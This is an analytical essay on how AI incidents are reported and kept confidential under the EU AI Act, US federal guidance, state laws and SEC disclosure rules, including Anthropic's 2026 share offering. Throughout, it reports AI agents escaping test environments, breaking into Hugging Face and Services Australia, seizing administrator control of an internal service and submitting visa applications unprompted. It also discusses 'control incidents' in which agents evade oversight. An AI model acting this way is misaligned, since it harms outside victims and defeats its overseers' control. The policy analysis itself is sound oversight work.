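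### The European rule and the AI Office's inquiry

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. It also lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena think American agencies could learn this way of incidents that no American law requires anyone to report.

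The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay" for the companies that sign it. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The shorter deadlines for disruptions and breaches make sense if the aim is to stop damage from spreading. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories also commit to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but this commitment does not cover incident reports.

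OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to, for two separate reasons.

Commentators disagree about whether the breach was a "serious incident" under the Act. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta conclude that the breach arguably falls outside all of these. The Commission has clarified in guidelines that cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidelines aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The closest fit in the Act's definition is probably harm to property, but whether the breach qualifies depends on whether copying four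 private code repositories is serious enough.

The other dispute is whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing, since it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays comments that Euronews collected. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on the official's view the Act covers the breach.

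Scannell's reading is probably closer to the wording, but it would leave the AI Office unable to deal with the most serious incidents of 2026, which happened while companies were testing their models. The Commission's reading avoids this problem but makes the duty depend on who the victim is. If the same agents had attacked a company with only American customers, OpenAI might not have had that duty, and a developer may not know on the first day whose customers its agents have affected. Arnold and Llerena describe the attackers as agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption is harder to apply to it, even though OpenAI was running it without its usual safeguards.

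OpenAI's practice suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. In September, independent security researchers reported publicly that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal incident report about this with the AI Office. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Neither incident seems as serious as the Hugging Face breach. But outsiders could not assess the RubyGems incident until the researchers published, and the AI Office had no formal report to compare with their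 account.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. On the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Office had sent requests but did not name the recipients. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that Virkkunen had told the Office's scientific advisers on October 9 that the requests covered three topics, including security and whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

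The timing of these requests is unclear. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24 and reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. If OpenAI's request was among them, the Office sent it two days before OpenAI published its technical report. In that case, "insufficient" describes a record with much less information than the current one. A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law. While OpenAI's notice is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company told the Office too little or the Office wanted more than the Act requires.

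### The federal demand, guidance and bills

After Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications in October, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents with their models at once and to repair any harm quickly. According to Hoefer, the task force then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches and other incidents to the federal government. No statute clearly supports the demand, and no court could fine a company for missing a deadline. A company that ignored the demand would risk displeasing the government, which may well be enough to make firms that want federal contracts comply.

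In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. They use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or preserve human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an outsider's malicious instructions were the primary cause.

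A "control near-miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Companies can share information about both incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. Under the guidance, they should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

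The Hugging Face breach clearly fits this definition, because the agents got onto the internet after OpenAI had tried to keep them off it. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit too, because the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. In both cases, nobody has to decide whether a model was being deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe has increased. The definition is much better than the states' for deciding quickly whether to report, but companies don't have to use it.

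Other federal bodies can ask for documents after an incident. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. The Securities and Exchange Commission's incident rule applies only to public companies, and only to cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors.

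Congress is considering several proposals. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This would come close to making the federal definition compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Of these, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

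On-site evaluators would not have to wait for a report, and a company seeking approval would have to supply capability information before the public could use the model. Both arrangements would give the government much more information than it gets now. How much the public learned would depend largely on what the new regulator chose or was required to publish, and on whether a court treated the rest as confidential commercial information under Exemption 4.

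### How low the threshold should be

Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law covers only mass harm, governments will learn from the reports only what they would have learned from the news. They want companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that expose failures of safety and security. Companies would have to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if no harm followed. Because the current reports require only a few sentences, Arnold and Llerena see little reason to limit them to disasters.

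OpenAI's timeline supports them. On July 5, responders found that the company's agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. Nobody outside OpenAI was affected, so the takeover involved neither the physical injury that the states require nor any harm on the European list. But it fits the federal definition of a control incident. Under a compulsory 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before its agents started breaking into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have been July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

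A regulator probably could not have done anything useful in those three days, given that Services Australia took a day and a half to open an email. But a manager who had a duty to explain the takeover to a government within a day might have asked harder questions before allowing OpenAI to resume its cyber evaluations on July 7.

GovAI wants to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that happen in training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the more serious incidents, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and regulators would check that they had fixed it and share the lessons across the industry. GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. That would have helped Hugging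 Face, which published its account of the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

The main objection to lower reporting thresholds is that they would produce too many reports. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents. If one in a million met a loose definition of a near miss, that search alone would have produced about 481 reports. A small state office would struggle to read them all and could easily overlook an important one. Reporting also takes engineers' time away from repairing the fault.

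A broad reporting duty can also make companies assess risks less carefully. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a report, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law also sets minimum standards for assessments. Candid reports also create legal risk. Hoefer observes that an honest account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Making reporting voluntary does not remove these incentives, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

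These objections are mostly about how much a company must write and how soon, so they don't justify the current threshold. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a brief notice first and the details after the event is over if a full report would interfere with the response. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports. These would suit near misses, which are useful mainly for showing patterns across many events. An office could probably handle 481 near misses if they arrived in four quarterly tables.

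Arnold and Llerena go too far, however, in including events like the Hugging Face breach among those that may allow a more relaxed timeline. A late first notice could do a lot of damage in such a case, even if a late full report would do little. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials, and Services Australia was running a portal with a flaw that it didn't know about but OpenAI did. Whenever an agent has entered somebody else's system, developers should have to send a short notice to the system's owner and the regulator within days at most.

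New York could move in this direction without passing another law, because its new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident. California's emergency office has no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

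## What may a company keep out of its public securities filings?

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a detailed account of its business, finances and risks, and it needs a legal ground for omitting anything the rules require. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, officials keep incident reports confidential by default. Anthropic has been subject to both systems since its shares began trading in November 2026.

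*The LLM Public Offering*, by Jia, predicted that whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI listed first would be the first frontier AI company to face the full disclosure requirements of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google went public in 2004, so this holds only among companies that do little besides AI. This distinction matters because what a company must tell investors depends partly on how large a risk is compared with the rest of its business.

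### Why the law starts from publication

Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934 to protect investors from people who manipulate share prices. A House committee wrote at the time that "there cannot be honest markets without honest publicity". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted that line in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and added that Congress had wanted to replace *caveat emptor* (buyer beware) with "a philosophy of full disclosure".

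Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, much as a developer knows more about its model than the people the model might harm. But securities laws protect investors, so they require a company to publish what investors need to know, which may be quite different from what potential victims need to know.

### How courts decide whether a fact is material

The legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC from its founder's family, and five of its nominees had joined TSC's board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National, and the shareholders approved. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document asking for shareholders' votes left out facts about how much control National already had and how good the terms were.

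An appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court found this too broad, because managers who feared lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Under its own test, a fact counts as material only if reasonable shareholders would be substantially likely to see it as important when deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to change the vote.

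In *Basic*, the Court applied the same test to buying and selling shares. Basic Inc. had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was talking to Combustion Engineering. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

Basic wanted a rule that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. One argument for this was that talks often collapse, so news of them could mislead investors. The Court replied, quoting a lower court, that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". Another argument was that a clear rule is easier for managers to follow. The Court agreed, but did not think this justified ignoring the purpose of the law. OpenAI's wish to give the Australian government the full story first has the same weakness as the first argument, because people can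 cope with a provisional account if it is labeled as provisional.

When an event may never happen, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces a 90 percent chance of a $5 million fine and a 2 percent chance of a court order that would stop sales of its main product and cost it $5 billion. The expected cost of the fine is $4.5 million (0.9 × $5 million), or 0.045 percent of the company's value. The expected cost of the order is $100 million (0.02 × $5 billion), or 1 percent. The order is therefore much more likely to be material, although it will probably never be issued. The Court did not require this calculation or set a percentage, and a reasonable investor may well give a small chance of losing half the company's value more weight than its expected cost.

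Weak evidence can be material too. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, investors sued the maker of the cold remedy Zicam over reports that the product had caused users to lose their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were not statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court let the claim go ahead and again declined to set a bright-line rule. An AI developer might similarly have only two or three examples of a model attacking a real target. Those examples would show little about how often the model does so, but they might still worry investors.

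A company does not always have to publish a material fact at once. Basic also argued that negotiations need secrecy, and the Court replied that this concerns when a company has a duty to disclose, not whether the fact is material. Basic could have answered "no comment" instead of denying the talks. Other rules, such as those on Form 8-K reports of major events, determine when a listed company must disclose.

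### Applying for confidential treatment

Rules 406 and 24b-2 let a company ask the SEC to keep part of a required filing from the public. Companies use them almost entirely for contracts important enough to the business that they must be filed as exhibits. For an AI developer, these could include an agreement to buy computing power. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 1* (1997) lists prices, technical specifications and milestone payments as typical examples of what companies want to hide.

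The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) sets out the current procedure:

1. The company files the contract publicly without the confidential passages and marks each place where it has removed something.
2. It sends the SEC a paper application with a complete copy of the contract, in which it identifies those passages.
3. It names the exemption in the Freedom of Information Act that it relies on, usually Exemption 4 for confidential commercial information, and explains why the exemption applies.
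4. It justifies the length of time for which it wants confidentiality.
5. It explains in detail why investors don't need the information, which usually means arguing that the information isn't material.
6. It consents in writing to the SEC giving the information to other government agencies and to Congress.
7. SEC staff review the application and raise any doubts by telephone, and the company replies in writing. If they grant the application, they post an order with the company's public filings. They also post an order if they finally refuse, though a company can withdraw first.

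Under the 1997 bulletin, which the SEC has since replaced, its staff could be strict. They wanted an exact date on which confidentiality would end, with reasons tied to the contract. A 2001 addendum set the usual limit at ten years. When companies agreed to let the SEC share their information only if it notified them each time, the staff rejected the condition. Other companies lost their protection through carelessness, such as blacking out text that remained legible or removing a price from one page but not another.

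Readers know from the published order that an official has approved the omission and when the approval ends. They will not have either piece of information about an incident report to California.

When an order is about to expire and the contract still matters, the company can publish the full text or ask for more time. If the SEC first issued the order less than three years ago, the company can use a short form to affirm that its earlier application is still accurate and briefly explain why it needs an extension. The extension can last three, five or ten years, according to *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information in Agreements* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2023). After three years, the company has to make the whole case again and attach the contract, the original order and its past correspondence with the staff. Extending an older order therefore takes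 more work, which seems right because a price from five years ago is usually less sensitive than a current one.

### Redacting without asking

Most companies no longer apply to the SEC for permission to redact contracts. Since April 2019, a company has been able to redact most contracts without applying, as long as the omitted information is not material and the company customarily and actually treats it as private. The company must state on the contract's first page that it has omitted such information, mark each omission with a symbol such as "[***]", and note the redaction in the list of exhibits. At first, it also had to believe that publication would cause competitive harm, but the SEC dropped this condition after the Supreme Court removed the same requirement from Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act.

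Under these rules, the company doesn't send the SEC a full copy, justify a period of confidentiality or receive an order. SEC staff can ask for the complete contract to check a redaction, and they can require the company to file a new version with fewer redactions. Breheny and colleagues explain that only the staff's first request and the letter closing the review become public, so outsiders never see what the staff questioned or how the company answered.

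Redactions made without an SEC order have no expiry date. A company whose original order is more than three years old may switch to the redaction rules, and the SEC expects that many, if not most, will. As a result, some contract terms that were once due to become public on a set date no longer are. Secrecy can still end if the missing terms come out elsewhere, because the company may then have to file a corrected exhibit.

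Letting companies decide what to withhold is a reasonable way to save work when the information is contract prices. The SEC received more than 1,000 confidentiality applications in 1996 alone, and most were of little consequence. The same approach would be a poor model for AI incidents, because the company decides whether the information matters and nobody has to review that decision.

### Information given to SEC staff outside a filing

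Companies also send documents to the SEC that they don't have to publish, such as answers to an investigator's questions. If no more specific procedure applies, a company can request confidentiality under Rule 83 (eCFR, *Confidential treatment procedures under the Freedom of Information Act*). It marks every page "Confidential Treatment Requested by [name]" and sends a written request with the documents.

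The SEC doesn't decide whether the request is justified until somebody asks for the record. The company then has ten calendar days to explain, among other things, what harm publication would cause, how it has protected the information and how easily a competitor could get it elsewhere. If it misses the deadline, the SEC may treat the request as abandoned. If the SEC rejects the request, the company can appeal to the SEC's General Counsel and then go to court, and the SEC normally holds the record back while the case continues.

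A confidentiality request lapses after ten years unless the company renews it, and each renewal lasts another ten. If a company never asked for confidentiality, the SEC presumes it has given up its right to object to disclosure on business grounds.

An office that receives AI incident reports could easily copy much of Rule 83. Officials would not have to rule on every redaction when a report arrived, but a company that wanted to keep old reports secret would have to renew its request and, if someone asked for the reports, justify it. The ten-year period suits a contract but would be far too long for most incident reports, because AI changes so quickly. Rule 83 also depends on outsiders requesting records, which they can do only if they know or guess that the records exist.

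### Anthropic's offering, from confidential draft to first trade

A company preparing to sell shares for the first time can have the SEC review its registration statement, usually on Form S-1, before the public sees it. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) opened this option to all companies. A company must promise to publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the offering to investors. If there is no road show, it must promise to publish them at least 15 days before the date it wants the registration to take effect.

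Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential submission on June 1 in a few sentences. It filed the S-1 publicly on October 26 and launched its road show 15 days later, on November 10. On November 18, the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic priced the shares. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a draft to the SEC | That the draft exists; no price or number of shares |
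| October 26 | Anthropic files the S-1 publicly | Its finances, governance and risk factors |
| November 10 | Road show begins | 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each |
| November 18 | Registration takes effect; Anthropic sets the price | 980 million shares at $83 each |
| November 19 | Trading begins | The market price |
| Mid-December at the earliest | SEC may release its correspondence with Anthropic | What the staff asked about the drafts, and Anthropic's answers |

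The SEC's staff could therefore read about Anthropic's business for 147 days before the public could, and the public then had 24 days before the first trade. This probably did investors little harm, because they could not buy the shares during the confidential period. The deadline for making the filing public falls before investors have to decide whether to buy. In an AI incident, however, the people at risk may already be exposed, as Hugging Face was.

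Readers can also compare a company's drafts to see how it changed its description of a risk during the review. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the SEC publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which in Anthropic's case is after investors have bought the shares. Readers can still use them to check whether the regulator asked sensible questions. None of the state AI laws requires officials to publish a comparable record of how they handled an incident report.

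LexBlog notes that if a company abandons its offering, its draft filing may stay confidential permanently. That makes sense if disclosure is meant only to protect people who might buy the shares. But a draft could describe a serious danger to people who never planned to buy any, and cancelling the offering would not reduce that danger.

The JOBS Act keeps draft filings from smaller "emerging growth" companies confidential. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that this protection does not cover drafts submitted under the broader procedure that the SEC's staff created. It advises other companies to consider requesting confidential treatment under Rule 83 when they submit their drafts.

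The confidential review did not prevent Anthropic from publishing risk information elsewhere. The public learned of intrusions and mistaken form submissions by Anthropic's models before the S-1 became public.

### Regulation FD and telling some investors first

The SEC adopted Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", in 2000 to stop listed companies from giving important news to favoured analysts and fund managers before everyone else. If a company deliberately tells such people material information that is not public, it must publish the information at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within about a day of a senior official realising what happened.

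The rule covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade on the news. It doesn't stop a developer from reporting an incident to a regulator in confidence or contacting a company its AI agent has attacked. It also exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential and to those who already owe the developer a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers.

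AI developers may need that exception more often than most companies. Jia observes that their cloud and chip suppliers are often also their investors. If a developer found a flaw that put a supplier's servers at risk, it might have to warn an investor who could respond by selling the developer's shares. A confidentiality agreement signed in advance would let the developer warn the supplier without publishing details of the flaw.

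### Which AI risks investors would hear about

The SEC does not allow a company to omit material information from an exhibit, even if the company has always kept it private. This limit is much tighter than those in Exemption 4 and the state AI laws. The 1997 bulletin lists the name of a key supplier and important contingency clauses as examples of facts that may be material. So a developer could omit the price it pays for computing power, but probably not a clause letting its main supplier cut off service after a serious incident.

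Most AI risk information never faces this test, however, because the test applies only to information that a company has to file. Jia notes that the SEC's current rules do not specifically address modern AI risks. No rule requires an S-1 to list near misses or include the results of dangerous-capability tests. Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe the main risks to its business, but the company can often do so in fairly general terms. It must also add any material information that investors need so that its other statements don't mislead them.

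Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and was disappointed. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of aligning its models as ordinary ones, and downplays the danger "quite a lot". He also describes S-1s as mostly repetitious boilerplate, which is close to the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court feared in 1976. This is one commentator's judgement, and he wanted more frankness about catastrophe than lawyers usually put in a prospectus. Still, investors can't learn what a particular model did in a particular test from a general warning that models may behave unexpectedly.

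A company's size also affects whether a harm is material. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Paying in full for $1 billion of property damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, would cost Anthropic less than 0.07 percent of that value. Investors would probably still care, because customers might leave and governments might restrict the company's models. But a harm with few such consequences for the company could be immaterial however badly it affected other people. The same failure could also be material at a company that sells little except AI and immaterial at one with a large advertising business.

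Materiality fits fairly well with one distinction in AI risk information, between general findings and operational details. An investor may want to know that a model can break into well-defended networks, because this affects whether the developer can sell it, but has no use for the attack code. A developer could therefore meet its duties to investors by publishing the general finding and withholding the operational details.

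Bostrom argues that even a general finding can be hazardous, but Rules 406 and 24b-2 contain no exception for a material fact that would be dangerous to publish. The 1997 bulletin mentions separate national security rules, 171 and 0-6, which apply to information the government has classified. To use them, a developer would first have to persuade an agency to classify its finding.

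## When must a listed company disclose an incident, and who can delay it?

A listed company must report certain events on the SEC's Form 8-K within four business days. In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to these events, as Item 1.05. The report is public, and the company generally needs the U.S. Attorney General's approval to delay it, which is close to the opposite of how California treats AI incidents.

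### What Item 1.05 covers and when the deadline starts

The SEC (2023) defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This includes accidents, such as a company exposing its customers' data by mistake. The systems can also belong to a cloud provider, since a company could otherwise escape the rule by renting all its computers.

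The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC preferred this to the date of discovery because a company can seldom tell on the day it discovers an incident whether it is material. By the time the company can tell, it should already have most of the information it needs for the form.

A company could abuse this by putting off the decision, so the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" and gives examples of unreasonable delay. A board committee may not postpone its usual meeting to avoid making the decision, and a company may not extend its internal deadlines for assessing an incident's severity. An unfinished investigation doesn't justify delay either. If intruders have reached a company's "crown jewels", it may know enough to call the incident material before it knows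 how much they took. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating, which would have been a poor reason under this rule.

The report need only describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the company. The SEC originally proposed that companies also state whether the incident was continuing, whether data had been compromised and whether they had fixed the problem. It dropped these requirements after commenters warned that the details could help attackers. Companies may also omit technical information about their response, systems and vulnerabilities if disclosing it would hinder the repair. A company that doesn't yet know the impact must add it later in an amendment, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure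 of Cybersecurity*.

Many commenters wanted companies to be allowed to delay disclosure until they had contained the incident. The SEC refused. It accepted that merely disclosing an incident might sometimes tip off an attacker, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk. People who have to protect themselves, such as the Hugging Face users who needed to replace their access tokens, have an even stronger claim to early notice.

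A few commenters proposed that a company file a confidential report with the SEC while law enforcement investigated an incident, then unseal it when the investigation ended. The SEC instead chose a delay controlled by the Attorney General. It also confirmed that a company can warn other companies and the government as soon as it discovers an incident, and that such a warning doesn't by itself start the four-day disclosure period.

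### How the Attorney General can delay a report

To allow a delay, the Attorney General must determine that disclosure poses a "substantial risk to national security or public safety" and notify the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the date the report was due, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. Without an SEC order for further delay, a company can therefore delay disclosure by at most 60 days for public safety alone and 120 days for national security.

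The Department of Justice (2023) has published guidelines on how it decides. It considers how dangerous publication would be, and a very dangerous incident doesn't qualify if the company can safely announce it. The department expects that companies can usually describe an incident in general enough terms to avoid the danger. It lists three situations in which a company might have grounds to ask for a delay:

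- the attackers used a technique that has no well-known defence, such as exploiting a flaw with no patch, and the report could lead to more attacks;
- the report would leave a system holding sensitive government information open to further attack;
- the report would undermine repairs to critical infrastructure or another critical system.

A government agency can also recommend a delay, for instance to protect a confidential source or an operation to arrest the hackers. The delay may cover only part of the report, so a company might have to publish the date of an incident while withholding the method. If the danger passes early, the department can end the delay.

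The department has only the four business days before the report is due to make its first decision, so it encourages companies to contact the FBI before they finish assessing materiality. Crowell & Moring's *FBI Offers Pathway to Request Delay of SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* warns that the FBI will not process a request unless the company submits it immediately after deciding that it has to disclose.

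The Justice Department twice allowed AT&T to delay disclosing a 2024 breach. That April, hackers copied records of calls and texts made by nearly all its mobile customers over several months in 2022, and AT&T learned of the theft the same month, according to OPB's *AT&T says call and text data was stolen* (2024). AT&T (2024) disclosed in its public filing of July 12 that the department had approved the delays on May 9 and June 5. The company filed 64 days after the first approval, about as long as two 30-day delays allow.

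AT&T's filing gives the dates of the approvals but not the reason for them. A planned arrest is a plausible reason, since the company was helping law enforcement to arrest those responsible. The delay was bad for customers, whom AT&T had not yet notified when it filed. The stolen records contained no names, but AT&T acknowledged that people can often match a phone number to a name with free online tools. Some records also identified the cell sites a phone had used, which can reveal roughly where its owner was. A customer hiding from a violent former partner, for example, would have wanted to know in May that these records had been stolen.

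The delay seems easier to justify for F5, which makes networking products. Intruders had stolen source code for its BIG-IP products. The Justice Department approved a delay on September 12, 2025, according to F5 (2025), and the company disclosed the theft about a month later. Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident* (2025) reports that F5's security update that October covered 44 newly listed flaws, and that internet scans had found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems. Announcing the theft before the update was ready would have encouraged other attackers to look for flaws that F5's customers couldn't yet fix. Once the update was out, customers could respond to the news by installing it.

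In both cases, the public eventually learned about the delay and who had approved it, which the state AI laws don't guarantee.

### Delayed disclosure in the European Union

In the EU, the company decides whether to delay disclosure. Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on the price of the company's securities. The company may wait if publishing immediately would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. When it publishes, it must tell the financial regulator about the delay and explain in writing why the delay was allowed, although some countries require the explanation only on request.

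Article 17 sets no maximum length for a delay, but the company must publish as soon as possible once the information is no longer confidential, including when a rumour is accurate enough to show that it has leaked. The American delay has a fixed end date, and a leak does not automatically end it, though the Justice Department could decide that publication no longer poses a risk. Under the European rule, AT&T might have been able to delay disclosure for longer than 64 days, but an accurate press report in the first week could have forced it to publish.

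The EU's Listing Act of 2024 changed the conditions for delaying disclosure, with effect from June 5, 2026. Before then, a company could delay disclosure only if the delay was unlikely to mislead the public. Now the delayed information must not contrast with the company's latest public statement on the same matter. A company that has announced that it contained an incident therefore can't delay disclosing that the incident wasn't contained.

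The other change requires a company in a drawn-out process, such as merger talks, to publish only the final event and not the intermediate steps. This should matter little for a break-in, which has already happened by the time the company investigates it. But a company might argue that the investigation is the process and its conclusion is the final event. OpenAI's original reasoning in Australia was close to this.

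Article 17 applies to companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities on an EU market. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing does not bring it under the rule. For AI incidents, the European condition on confidentiality is more useful than the rest of the rule, because a developer often delays disclosure to protect its "legitimate interests".

### The campaign to repeal Item 1.05

Five American banking and securities groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. They repeated the request in an April 2026 letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). In the letter, they also asked the SEC to repeal Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

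The groups argue that banks already report incidents to the government in confidence, under at least ten separate federal requirements. If a bank must also tell the public during an attack, it may tip off the attackers before officials have warned other potential victims. The bank must also describe the incident before it knows all the facts, and shareholders or insurers may later use its mistakes against it. The groups consider the Attorney General's delay too narrow and too complicated, especially for small companies, and point out that a government shutdown could hold up the process.

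The complaint about early mistakes is partly justified. The SEC's limited protection from fraud claims covers a late Item 1.05 report but not a misleading one. SIFMA and the other groups ask the SEC to state explicitly that the legal protection for forward-looking statements covers forecasts about an incident's scope, impact and repair. That would solve much of the problem without repealing the rule.

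Their argument from the number of filings is weaker. Companies can report other incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01 of the same form. According to the letter, about 50 cyber filings have used that item since May 2024, while Item 1.05 filings more than halved in 2025. The groups conclude that companies don't need a separate mandatory item. But in May 2024 a senior SEC official told companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. We would expect the same shift if companies were following that advice, so it is weak evidence of whether they would report material incidents if they didn't have to.

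American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* describes a newer argument that AI can turn a public breach notice into a working attack at machine speed. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the five groups, made this claim in a blog post titled "When Disclosure Becomes a Zero Day." Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America said that even if the notice contains no technical details, an AI system could monitor the SEC's public database for companies already weakened by an attack, then scan their computers for a way in.

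Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, replied that calling such a filing a roadmap for attackers "is a stretch". A company doesn't have to identify the flaw or explain how the attackers got in. He accepts that confidential sharing and public disclosure differ in principle, but says the banks wrongly treat one as a substitute for the other. Confidential sharing gives network defenders technical details, while public disclosure lets investors see how often companies suffer serious incidents and judge how well they manage the risk.

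The findings American Banker also cites, from a British assessment in 2024 and a Google report in January 2025, are out of date. Those reports found that AI was mostly helping attackers do familiar things faster, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, so the banks are right to take automated attacks seriously.

A filing doesn't necessarily make such an attack more likely. The names of listed banks are public, so an attacker with cheap, automated tools could scan every listed bank without reading any filings. Knowing which bank is already in trouble is most useful to an attacker who has time for only a few targets. If AI makes attacks quicker and cheaper, that information should become less useful, although an attacker might still prefer a bank whose security staff are busy.

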